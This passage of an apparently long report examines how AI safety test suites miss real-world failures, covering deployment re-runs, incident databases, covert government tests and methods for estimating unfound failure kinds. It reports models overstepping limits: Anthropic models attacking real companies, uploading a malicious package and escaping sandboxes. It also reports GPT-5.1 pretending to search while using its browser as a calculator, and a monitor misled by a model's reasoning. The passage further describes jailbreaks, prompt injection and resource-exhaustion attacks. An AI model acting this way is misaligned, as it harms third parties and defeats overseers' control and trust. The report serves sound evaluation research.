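Reading a random sample avoids that bias. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of the mental-health chatbot Ash, combined an automated audit of 20,000 conversations with a random sample of 600 that clinicians read without knowing what the software had flagged. The study reports the result as an upper bound. If reviewers find no missed cases in *n* conversations, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 600 conversations that is 0.5%, which would still allow up to 5,000 missed cases in a million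 conversations. The bound also covers only users who agreed to share their data and failures that a clinician would recognise.

Outsiders rarely see how people use AI models. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a pilot that lets some outside researchers study Claude's use through a tool formerly called Clio, which summarises groups of conversations to protect users' privacy. Testers hired to attack the tool could not identify any user. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that the testers did not consider an attacker who plants conversations to draw out other users' details, so the privacy problem that limits access is not fully solved.

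### Re-running old conversations on a new model

A company that reads its logs finds failures only after users have encountered them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way for OpenAI to find them earlier. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Judge models then checked these replies for failures. After release, the same judges measured how often each type of failure occurred in real use.

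The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When the real frequency of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the re-runs predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that earlier models had failed, predicted it 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Hard prompts can still show whether a model can fail, but a better score on them is weak evidence that users will see fewer failures.

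For GPT-5.4, the re-runs were only about as accurate overall as a forecast that every failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one.

GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, which the team calls calculator hacking. The team established after release that an automated audit of the re-runs would have found this beforehand. The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for the same behavior, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the re-run environment and the real product.

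A detector model labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled re-runs of those conversations as tests at close to the same rate, so using re-runs reduces the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

Samples of real conversations can still miss rare, severe failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Past conversations also contain no examples of people using features that do not exist yet.

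Only the developer has access to the best data for this method. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute: about 100,000 WildChat conversations, whose users agreed in 2023 and 2024 to their publication. The estimates were typically within a factor of three of the real rates. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, such as lying about the use of a tool, than for the rest. Outside auditors can therefore use public conversations to learn a fair amount about failures in ordinary chat, but little about those in agents.

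### Incident databases

Volunteers and researchers fill public incident databases mainly from news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It considers these counts severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only above a high threshold. It also interprets the increase as a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment, but wider use and more press attention would also raise the count.

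News stories can also get the cause wrong. When Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against their most detailed sources, they corrected 76, and the sources contradicted two outright. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. A developer who doesn't check the sources could write a test for an AI failure that never happened.

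The team then built 108 replications of 96 incidents and reproduced the reported harm in 89% of them. That figure is generous, because one harmful session was enough to count as a reproduction and the team repaired and reran replications that failed. The per-session rates are more informative. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% of control sessions.

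Incident records are most useful for showing what kinds of failure a suite ignores. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm in Wang and colleagues' study, 62 involved no attacker; the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares its 487 records with the prompt-injection benchmark InjecAgent. All 1,054 of InjecAgent's test cases need an attacker, while the registry has 92 failures without one. InjecAgent was not meant to test such failures, but a developer who relies on injection benchmarks for agent safety leaves that risk untested.

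Testing a model on its own may be unable to reveal some harms. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children, in settings that include schools, social networks and toys. They conclude that model-level tests alone cannot anticipate how children most often come to harm in these reports.

A news-based database has nearly the opposite bias to a conversation sample. Journalists cover a deleted database or a death, but not common, minor errors such as a slightly wrong answer about a tax form. Neither source picks up harm that nobody recognises, such as when an AI system gives false information about a person who never learns of it.

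### Flaw reports and bug bounties

Security researchers also look for weaknesses and report them to the developer, sometimes for a bounty. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to customers from this flaw. Of the 199 flaws in their registry that researchers disclosed responsibly, only two involved actual harm, compared with 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker.

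A flaw report can give a developer time to add a test before anyone gets hurt. The failure is also usually easier to reconstruct from a flaw report than from a news story, because the researcher has already made the attack work and can explain how.

At first only the researcher and the developer see the report, and the public may see it much later or never. Which problems get reported depends on who is looking for them. A single security blog was the first source for 75 of the registry's 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action. Bounties narrow the range further, since a programme that pays for prompt injections will mostly attract reports of prompt injections, and few people will document, unpaid, an agent that misreads its owner's instructions.

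### Covert tests by outsiders

An outsider can also test a product as an ordinary customer, without the developer's knowledge. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok this way. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that two of the platforms produced information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. Investigators judged the information feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts. None of it was new, but the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

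All four platforms' safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing or suspending an account, but GAO got around them with common techniques. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report, writes that the investigators began with ready-made prompts from NIST, MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. They succeeded once they improvised follow-ups based on each platform's answers. A test suite of only those ready-made prompts would have recorded four passes because it tested against too weak an attacker.

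Benchmarks may also fail to measure the combined effect of several replies. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies to the investigators and counted three that fell short of its current policy. A benchmark that scores replies one by one against that policy would have given ChatGPT more than 99%. OpenAI checked each reply against its own rules, while GAO asked whether the information as a whole would help an attacker, and a series of individually acceptable answers can do that.

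Developers can look up the conversations in their own logs, as OpenAI did, but GAO has not published its techniques or said which platform gave which result. With only one scenario per platform, the tests show that the failure was possible in spring 2026, but they cannot be used to rank the companies or estimate how often an attacker would succeed. They also provide no evidence about harms the investigators did not test for.

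### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

Four incidents at Anthropic in 2026 show the whole procedure and how easily it can go wrong. Each occurred in a capture-the-flag exercise, where a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic ran the exercises without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests.

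Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a fuller account Anthropic published in September, reports that the July search missed some transcripts with internet access, and with them a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. A search of 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

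- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and downloaded and changed user records.
- An internal research model broke into an outside system, then stopped when it realised that the system was real.
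- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried repeatedly to abandon the task, and attacked a third party when a fault kept it from quitting.

In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. To check this, researchers restarted the models partway through the transcripts with edited evidence. At one point in the Mythos 5 transcript, signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. This had no clear effect on what the model did next. It gave up its original route to PyPI only when the edited text stated that the host was live on the public internet. Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

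Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real. Further evidence barely changed how often it went on to interact with the company's site (69% of runs before, 67% after). A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A developer who had accepted the July explanation might have written a test of whether models recognise simulations, which would have missed this model's problem with permission.

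Anthropic's earlier system cards had reported milder forms of both behaviours, so the company already had the risk on its list. The gap was a missing test condition. The company says it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

No single condition explains all four incidents. The Opus 4.6 version never described its surroundings as simulated, and Opus 4.7's error concerned permission. A suite would need to vary at least whether the surroundings look real, whether the model has permission, and whether it can stop when the task is impossible. Long tasks may also need separate testing, because Mythos 5's willingness to admit possible harm rose sharply after one of the two points where software had condensed its context. Agent benchmarks were already known to neglect this condition.

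Anthropic built several new test scenarios with an internal version of Petri. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lies outside the permitted scope. In another, the model cannot finish an ordinary coding task without probing the limits of its sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, capture the flag | Runs with an attempted escape, sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
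| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The capture-the-flag test passes the check in step five, since Mythos 5 does much worse on it than any other model. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst in all the replications, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape the sandbox more often. Neither test can replace the other, because Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the capture-the-flag runs.

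The new tests differ from the incidents in two ways. The capture-the-flag scenario states a scope, while none of the original prompts said which systems were off limits. More fundamentally, the models took severely harmful actions only in test runs where they had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. That conclusion is correct in a simulation, whereas the original failure was reaching it wrongly. Anthropic also warns that its auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

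The search for further incidents has a similar weakness. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Any AI reviewer that reads such reasoning could miss similar cases in a company's logs.

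Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so fixing the configuration error would not have prevented those actions.

### Do benchmark scores predict incidents?

No published study appears to compare models' benchmark scores with their recorded incidents. Such a study would be hard to do with today's records. A widely used model will have more incidents than an obscure one even if it is safer, and Kumar and colleagues stress that their registry has no usage figures to correct for this. Many reports also do not name the model.

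Kumar and colleagues' comparison with InjecAgent covers what the benchmark tests, not how models score on it. Williams and colleagues checked test results against failure rates in real use, but only for one company's chat product and mostly for failures too minor to enter an incident database. Their 54% result for hard prompts supports Yu and colleagues' warning that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm.

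A feasible first step would be to run Wang and colleagues' replications on a dozen models that already have scores on the main agent benchmarks. If the models with the best safety scores also cause the least harm in the replications, developers would have some reason to trust the benchmarks to predict incidents of that kind.

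## Deciding which gaps to fill first

An audit usually finds more gaps than a team can fill. Before ranking them, it helps to estimate how much the searches so far have missed. A team that still finds new kinds of failure every week may do better to keep searching than to write tests for the ones it has already found.

### The chance that the next find is new

Suppose red-teamers have collected 500 successful attacks and sorted them into kinds, and 15 of those kinds have turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is

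kinds seen once / total finds = 15 / 500 = 3%

This is because, if you remove one of the 500 attacks at random, the chance that its kind does not appear among the other 499 is exactly 15 in 500, and the chance that the 501st attack is of a new kind is about the same. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. Software testers now use it to judge when to stop testing. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), it gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test input will expose an error when none has so far.

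The 3% is a share of future finds, not the number of undiscovered kinds. It could come from one undiscovered kind that makes up 3% of attacks or from 300 that make up 0.01% each. The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its finds. If five of the 15 are old attacks under new names, it falls to 2%, and if the team treats every reworded prompt as a new kind, it will be 100%.

The estimate is also rough with 500 finds. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds for any mix of common and rare kinds. For 500 finds, the bound guarantees only that the estimate is within 23 percentage points of the true value, at 95% confidence. Typical errors are much smaller, but when the estimate is 3%, the true value could easily be 2% or 5%.

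A simple count of the kinds of failure is less informative, because a short list could mean that the researchers found everything or that their categories are broad. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) lists three published collections of model failures, each with between 8 and 20 named categories, and the largest has about 300,000 failures. The paper suggests drawing repeated subsamples of increasing size and plotting how many kinds each contains. If the curve is still rising at the full sample, more searching will probably find new kinds.

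### What two teams have in common

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of kinds. Ecologists developed it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and checking how many animals in the next catch are marked.

Suppose two teams test the same model independently. Team A finds 40 kinds of failure and team B finds 30, with 12 in common. B found 12 of A's 40, or 30%. If B finds 30% of everything, its 30 kinds are 30% of 100:

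40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The teams have seen 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 kinds, so about 42 remain unseen. Chapman's correction for small counts, described in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, giving a total of about 97. The 95% interval around that total runs from about 65 to 129, so the number of unseen kinds could be anywhere from about 7 to 71.

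*Beyond Automation* (2026) reports real counts of this sort from two groups of penetration testers, who look for ways to break into computer systems. The group helped by language models made 104 distinct findings and the group without that help made 62, with 46 in common. Together they made 120, and the formula gives an estimated total of about 140, including those both groups missed.

That estimate is probably too low, because people tend to look in the same places. *STAR* (2024) notes that red-teamers drift towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit. Suppose a model has 100 kinds of failure, half of them easy to find and half hard. A finds 36 easy ones and 4 hard ones, and B finds 27 and 3. They will have about 20 in common, so the formula gives 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Since they have already found 50, they will think 10 remain when 50 do. Teams that divide the work between them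 will overestimate instead. If A and B had only 4 kinds in common, the formula would give 300.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested how well several incomplete logs can be used to estimate the number of actions AI agents took, in a setup where the true number was known. Two logs that tended to lose records in the same outages produced a 95% interval that contained the true number in only 10 of 277 usable runs. Adding a different kind of record, the state in which the agents left their environment, raised this to 269. In a simulation, Theodoro then made the logs a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in that final state. The interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so nothing in the output indicated the problem.

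For a test suite, this means comparing searches that have different blind spots. A red team and a collection of incident reports make a better pair than two auditing models from the same company. Developers can also check the estimate against a known total. *"Not Used Elsewhere"* describes a software inspection experiment in which Briand and colleagues put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents before professionals inspected them. A safety team could train a set of known bad behaviours into a model and see how many each search finds.

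### Attackers who adapt

Both methods treat finds as random draws from a fixed pool, but an attacker who learns from each attempt is not drawing at random. If a red-teamer in the Good–Turing example discovers a template that works and submits 300 variations, the estimate falls from 15/500 (3%) to 15/800 (1.9%), though nobody has learned anything about what is missing. This happened in the 2026 injection competition, where one participant supplied all 63 successful attacks in the leading group. A search rewarded for novelty raises the estimate instead, because nearly everything it finds is the only one of its kind.

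Such attackers cause further problems for capture–recapture. They copy each other's published successes, which increases the overlap between teams and lowers the estimate. They also invent techniques that did not exist when the first team searched, so there is no fixed total to estimate.

*STADS* (2018) examines a version of this problem in fuzzing, a kind of software testing in which one program feeds large numbers of generated inputs to another. It applies both Good–Turing and an estimate of the total number of kinds, and examines the bias that arises when the fuzzer uses earlier results to choose its next input. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a hundred probes, each shaped by the one before, amount to one trial. A partial remedy is therefore to count each attacker at most once per kind, which would reduce the 300 variations to one find.

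FAR.AI's random search for jailbreaks comes closer to meeting the assumptions, but an estimate based on it could cover only the jailbreaks that its 67 building blocks can produce. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) makes the same point about searches limited to a fixed list of harms. A high estimate is usually a good reason to keep searching, but a low one is a weak reason to stop.

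### Estimates and forecasts for language models

When applied to language models, these methods are mostly used to estimate how varied a model's answers are. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses Good–Turing to estimate how many different meanings a model could express in reply to one prompt. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) asked an open model the same question about oil producers 15 times and estimated how many new meanings five more answers would add. Some standard estimators overestimated this number because they are designed to count every meaning the model might ever produce.

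Theodoro mentions more closely related work that estimates how complete a security audit is when language models examine a web application from several angles. The target there is ordinary software, though, and examples that count kinds of attack on a language model are hard to find, even though evaluators want such a measure. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute says it is very unlikely to have found every relevant form of bad behaviour and that it is working on ways to gain confidence in its coverage.

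Forecasting is further along for known failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each query elicits a particular behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemistry. The largest of these probabilities tends to rise predictably as more queries are sampled, so the team could extrapolate from a test to a deployment with up to about 1,000 times as many queries. This helps to rank known gaps, since a failure absent from 10,000 test queries may still be likely among 10 million real ones, but it cannot show that the list of behaviours is complete.

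Collecting examples of rare failures still takes a lot of compute. *PosteriorBench* (2026), which benchmarks methods for collecting them, found that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling until the behaviour appears and then fine-tuning the model on those samples.

### How fast new attacks appear

The number of new attacks per paper is another indication of how much remains to be found. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether each attack mentioned in a paper was introduced by that paper. The last column below divides its count of new attacks by the number of papers.

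| Period | Papers | Mentions of attacks | New attacks | Share new | New per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| Early 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| Late 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| Early 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

The share of new attacks rose by more than a third, partly because papers mentioned fewer old ones. The average paper mentioned 8.1 attacks in late 2024 and 6.8 in early 2026. If papers had kept mentioning 8.1 attacks on average, the final share would have been about 17%.

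The label "new" is also uncertain. Gemini assigned it when a paper presented an attack as its own contribution. The team corrected 33 false claims, but a rediscovered attack still counts as new if no other paper contradicts the claim. Gemini also tends to miss obscure attacks, which could lower the share. Iyer and colleagues therefore call the share an apparent rate.

A new attack doesn't always create a gap. For example, a new role-play jailbreak adds little if the suite already tests role play with capable attackers. New attacks made up a larger share of mentions for service disruption (34%) than for jailbreaking (22%), but this doesn't necessarily mean service disruption should come first, because young fields have few old attacks to mention. In early 2023, the share for all attacks was 52%, based on only 21 mentions in three papers.

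The figures are good evidence that researchers can still invent new attacks, but they do not mean that a suite has a 20% chance of missing the next one.

### How often a failure would reach users

A gap deserves attention if the harm would be severe, many people or attackers could trigger the failure, there is evidence that it happens, and no other test or defence deals with it.

Exposure is the easiest of these to put a number on. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how common that kind is in real use:

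calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The paper illustrates this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, and shares from the WildChat conversations. Two of the four results in its main table do not match the numbers they supposedly come from.

| Category | Share of requests | Result as printed | Printed factors multiplied | With the appendix's refusal rates |
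| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |

The paper's appendix shows the likely cause. It gives a refusal rate of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, while the main table has both these rates and the results the other way round. In that table, violence is the more frequent problem, but recalculating with either set of refusal rates makes sexual content more frequent, by a factor of about six or ten. A developer who relied on the printed table would have picked the wrong category to address first.

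The corrected figures are still crude. The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, which may be worded quite differently. WildChat's users are not a random sample of the public, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and many of the requests counted as sexual content may be harmless. These problems probably don't explain a tenfold difference, though they might explain a twofold one.

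### For and against weighting by frequency

The argument for weighting gaps by how often they come up in real use is that a benchmark's mix of prompts is arbitrary. Two categories with equal refusal rates can differ a hundredfold in how many bad answers reach users. Without data on how often users encounter each risk, a team may prioritize whichever one is most vivid.

Products with the same score can also differ in potential harm because they reach different numbers of people. In a benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury. They still estimated about 14 times as much potential harm for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they assumed that ChatGPT reached 59% of the teenagers and Claude 3%.

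The main objection is that ranking gaps by frequency undervalues rare catastrophes. One successful request for help with a biological weapon could do more damage than a million rude replies. Multiplying frequency by severity should correct this, but few benchmarks measure severity. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 justify their levels.

Even with good data on severity, the choice of average matters. Yu and colleagues estimate a medium-sized platform's yearly liability for copyright violations at about $14,000. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate, a 1% share of jailbreak attempts, a 0.2% chance of a lawsuit, 3.65 million requests and a typical award of about $31,600. They deliberately chose an award from the middle of the range, but a few awards run to millions. If awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the spread they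 report, the average award is about 13 times the typical one and the expected liability is closer to $180,000. For a harm with a much longer tail, such as a pandemic, the typical case is almost useless for estimating the expected loss.

Past frequency also poorly predicts what attackers will do, because they can make a rare request common as soon as it starts to work. An average over all users hides harms concentrated in a small group. Gaikwad found harms in a current open model that English benchmarks missed but prompts in other languages revealed. If a language accounts for 0.1% of requests, its speakers would have almost no effect on a ranking by frequency, however badly the model served them.

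The better approach is to keep separate queues for common harms and possible catastrophes. Ranking gaps by frequency times severity works well for common harms, where real data can correct the estimates of both. Possible catastrophes need a reserved share of the testing budget and usually a different kind of test.

Kaur's calculations show why. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, a test with no failures must then shift those odds by a factor of 100. If the test has to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a shift that large takes 915 independent prompts without a failure. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that rate takes about 92,000.

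Skilled attackers can provide the same evidence in far fewer trials if they usually succeed against unsafe models and usually fail against safe ones. If a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, three independent failed campaigns would multiply the odds that the model is safe by more than 700. Those percentages are invented, and Kaur stresses that a real team would have to measure its success rate on a model known to have the dangerous capability.

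### An illustrative ranking of three gaps

Suppose a company sells access to an assistant that answers questions, reads email and browses the web. Its suite has three gaps:

- **Lost instruction:** the agent forgets a safety instruction when it condenses its context. This has happened at least once in real use, and none of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed tests for it.
- **Runaway reasoning:** an attacker makes the model think far longer than necessary. Published attacks have multiplied reasoning by up to 46 and, in another case, cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute.
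- **Mass-casualty help:** a user assembles dangerous information over many replies. The US Government Accountability Office did this on all four platforms it tested.

The numbers below are invented to show the method.

| Per million tasks | Lost instruction | Runaway reasoning | Mass-casualty help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks exposed | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Share in which the model fails | 5% | 80% | 20% |
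| Share of failures that other defences stop | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Failures that get through | 500 | 800 | 0.1 |
| Expected cost of each | $200 | $5 | $100,000 |
| Total expected cost | $100,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 |

Runaway reasoning ranks first by frequency alone but last once cost is included, because most failures waste only a few dollars of computing and spending limits stop nine in ten.

Where mass-casualty help ranks depends on a guess. Its $100,000 total assumes a 1 in 100,000 chance that the information leads to an attack costing $10 billion. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the total would be $1 million and this gap would come first. At 1 in 100 million, it would be $100 and the gap would come last. Nobody can narrow that range with data from ordinary use, so the company should put this gap in the separate queue and start on it immediately, using independent expert campaigns instead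 of a larger set of prompts.

Of the other two gaps, the lost instruction comes before runaway reasoning, assuming that runaway reasoning only wastes computing power. If runaway reasoning also caused one outage per million tasks, and each outage cost more than $96,000, it would move ahead.

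## Adding a new attack category

When researchers report a new attack, a developer first has to decide whether the suite needs a new category or only a few more cases in an old one. The attacks in a category share a target and defeat the same kind of defence, so the developer has to work out what the attacker gains and which defence would stop the attack. If both answers match an existing category, the attack is a variant and its cases belong in that category.

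### Category or variant?

A jailbreak that disguises a harmful request in a new cipher is clearly a variant of older cipher attacks. The attacker still wants harmful content, and a model that could decode every cipher would stop them all. A tester can send the same request in plain words, and if the model refuses it, the disguise caused the failure.

A new way of finding attacks does not by itself create a new category, because Iyer and colleagues classify a search program by the prompts it produces. A faster program that finds the same sort of nonsense strings as GCG belongs in the same category as GCG.

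*OverThink* (2025) describes a harder case, in which an attacker hides decoy problems in a document or web page. A model that reads it works through the problems before answering the user's question. The user still gets the expected answer, but the model may use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens. The attack targets the service's computing power, so it does not belong in the same category as injections that steal data.

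It is less obvious which defence would stop OverThink. Iyer and colleagues list it under instructional attacks, next to prompts that demand an enormous calculation. By their definitions it fits better under indirect injection, because a model that never took instructions from outside data would ignore the decoys. But *OverThink* found injection guardrails and filters largely ineffective. A cap on reasoning would limit the damage from both kinds of attack.

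The choice of category affects how the attack is tested. In an injection test, the attacker controls a web page and someone else pays for the wasted tokens, whereas in a test of direct requests, the attacker is a user who may have to pay for them. If the definitions don't settle which category fits, a tester can run the new attack against a system whose defences already stop the old category. If the attack gets through, it needs its own tests, regardless of which category it is placed in.

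### Threat model, subtypes and evidence

Adding a category takes eight steps: write a threat model, divide the category into subtypes, collect evidence, decide what to measure, write test cases, choose a scoring rule, run a pilot on several models, and check the results against acceptance criteria. Iyer and colleagues sketched the first four for service disruption through direct instructions, one of the empty cells in their audit. They ran no attacks, so the last four steps remain.

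For this category, the threat model should include the service's capacity, the attacker's budget (such as requests per minute), and who pays for the tokens. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) points out that an attacker who has to buy every token gains only if the damage exceeds the bill.

A common mistake is to give the attacker powers that no real attacker has. StakeBench, a benchmark for web agents introduced in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), does not let attackers rewrite a page's structure or see the agent's hidden state. The paper argues that benchmarks without such limits overstate risks. Testers can detect the mistake by taking away one of these powers and checking whether the attack's success rate falls sharply.

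Iyer and colleagues divide the category's 13 attack types into three subtypes:

- Computational exhaustion (six types): the model reasons or calculates far longer than the task needs.
- Functional degradation (three types): the model makes mistakes or refuses ordinary tasks.
- Resource consumption and safeguard exploitation (four types): the model writes far too much, for instance, or a safety filter raises false alarms and blocks legitimate users.

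The usual mistake when adding an attack category is to draw nearly all the test cases from one well-studied subtype, so that deleting the others barely changes the category's score. The published evidence is already concentrated in a few subtypes. Iyer and colleagues write that papers provide results for each subtype, but the four papers they list cover only three of the 13. Two are about overlong reasoning and one is about overlong answers. The fourth, CatAttack, found that irrelevant text tripled models' error rates and made 42% of queries exceed 1.5 times their token budget. None of the four covers false alarms in safeguards. A benchmark built on this evidence should mark the other ten subtypes as untested until they have test cases.

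Evidence is also easy to misread because papers calculate "amplification" in different ways.

| Source | Numerator | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *OverThink* | Reasoning tokens under attack | Reasoning tokens without the attack |
| *ReasoningBomb* (2026) | Tokens the model generates | Tokens in the prompt |
| *Persistent Billable State* (2026) | Input tokens over a whole session | Input tokens in the first call |

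Suppose a 100-token prompt normally leads to 1,000 tokens of output, and an attack of the same length leads to 10,000. The first method gives an amplification of 10, and the second gives 100. Halving the length of the attack would double the second figure to 200 without adding to the service's workload. The third method gives an ordinary five-call session with no attack a score of at least 5 if its context never shrinks.

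Only the first method compares an attack with a control run. *OverServe* (2026) makes this comparison for agents. In one pair of settings, an agent made 5 calls in each control run and 42 in each attacked run, an 8.4-fold increase. In another, the count rose from 5 to 40, but every attacked run stopped at a limit of 40 turns, so the eightfold increase may reflect the limit more than the attack. Many results at exactly the same maximum are a sign of such a limit.

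### Why a content judge misses these attacks

Iyer and colleagues propose five measures: the ratio of tokens with and without the attack, the delay, the cost, whether the answer is correct, and throughput (how many requests the service can handle under attack). A benchmark that scores only content would record every attack in this table as safe behaviour or miss it.

| Effect of the attack | What happens to users | Verdict on content alone | Measure that reveals it |
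| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlong reasoning | A correct answer arrives late | Safe | Tokens, delay, cost |
| Distraction | The answer is wrong | Safe | Correctness |
| False alarm in a safeguard | The model refuses an ordinary request | Safe | Correctness |
| Overload | Other users wait or get no answer | Nothing recorded | Throughput, delay |

The false alarm is the worst case because a benchmark that counts refusals as successes would raise the model's score when the attack works.

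*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) reports attacks through an agent's tools that raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times while the agent completed its task correctly. The test used simulated tools, so costs in a real product may differ.

Iyer and colleagues slightly overstate the gap when they write that none of their five measures appears in the six benchmarks they audited. AgentDojo reports how many ordinary tasks an agent completes under attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues note that this can be read as a form of robustness to denial of service. StakeBench, which came out after the audit, checks for repeated loops and failure to stop. Neither benchmark measures cost or throughput. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (September 2026) still listed standard benchmarks for resource exhaustion as future work.

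Measuring tokens alone is also not enough, because extra tokens do not necessarily slow the service for other users. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* found that earlier attacks, which had been reported to cause 7 to 10 times the normal delay, were ineffective on production serving systems and mostly slowed the attacker's own requests. Attacks on the software that schedules requests harmed other users far more. When an attack adds tokens without slowing other users, the token ratio is high but their waiting times do not change. A tester can see this only by sending ordinary requests alongside the attack, on the same kind of serving system as the product.

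### Writing and scoring the cases

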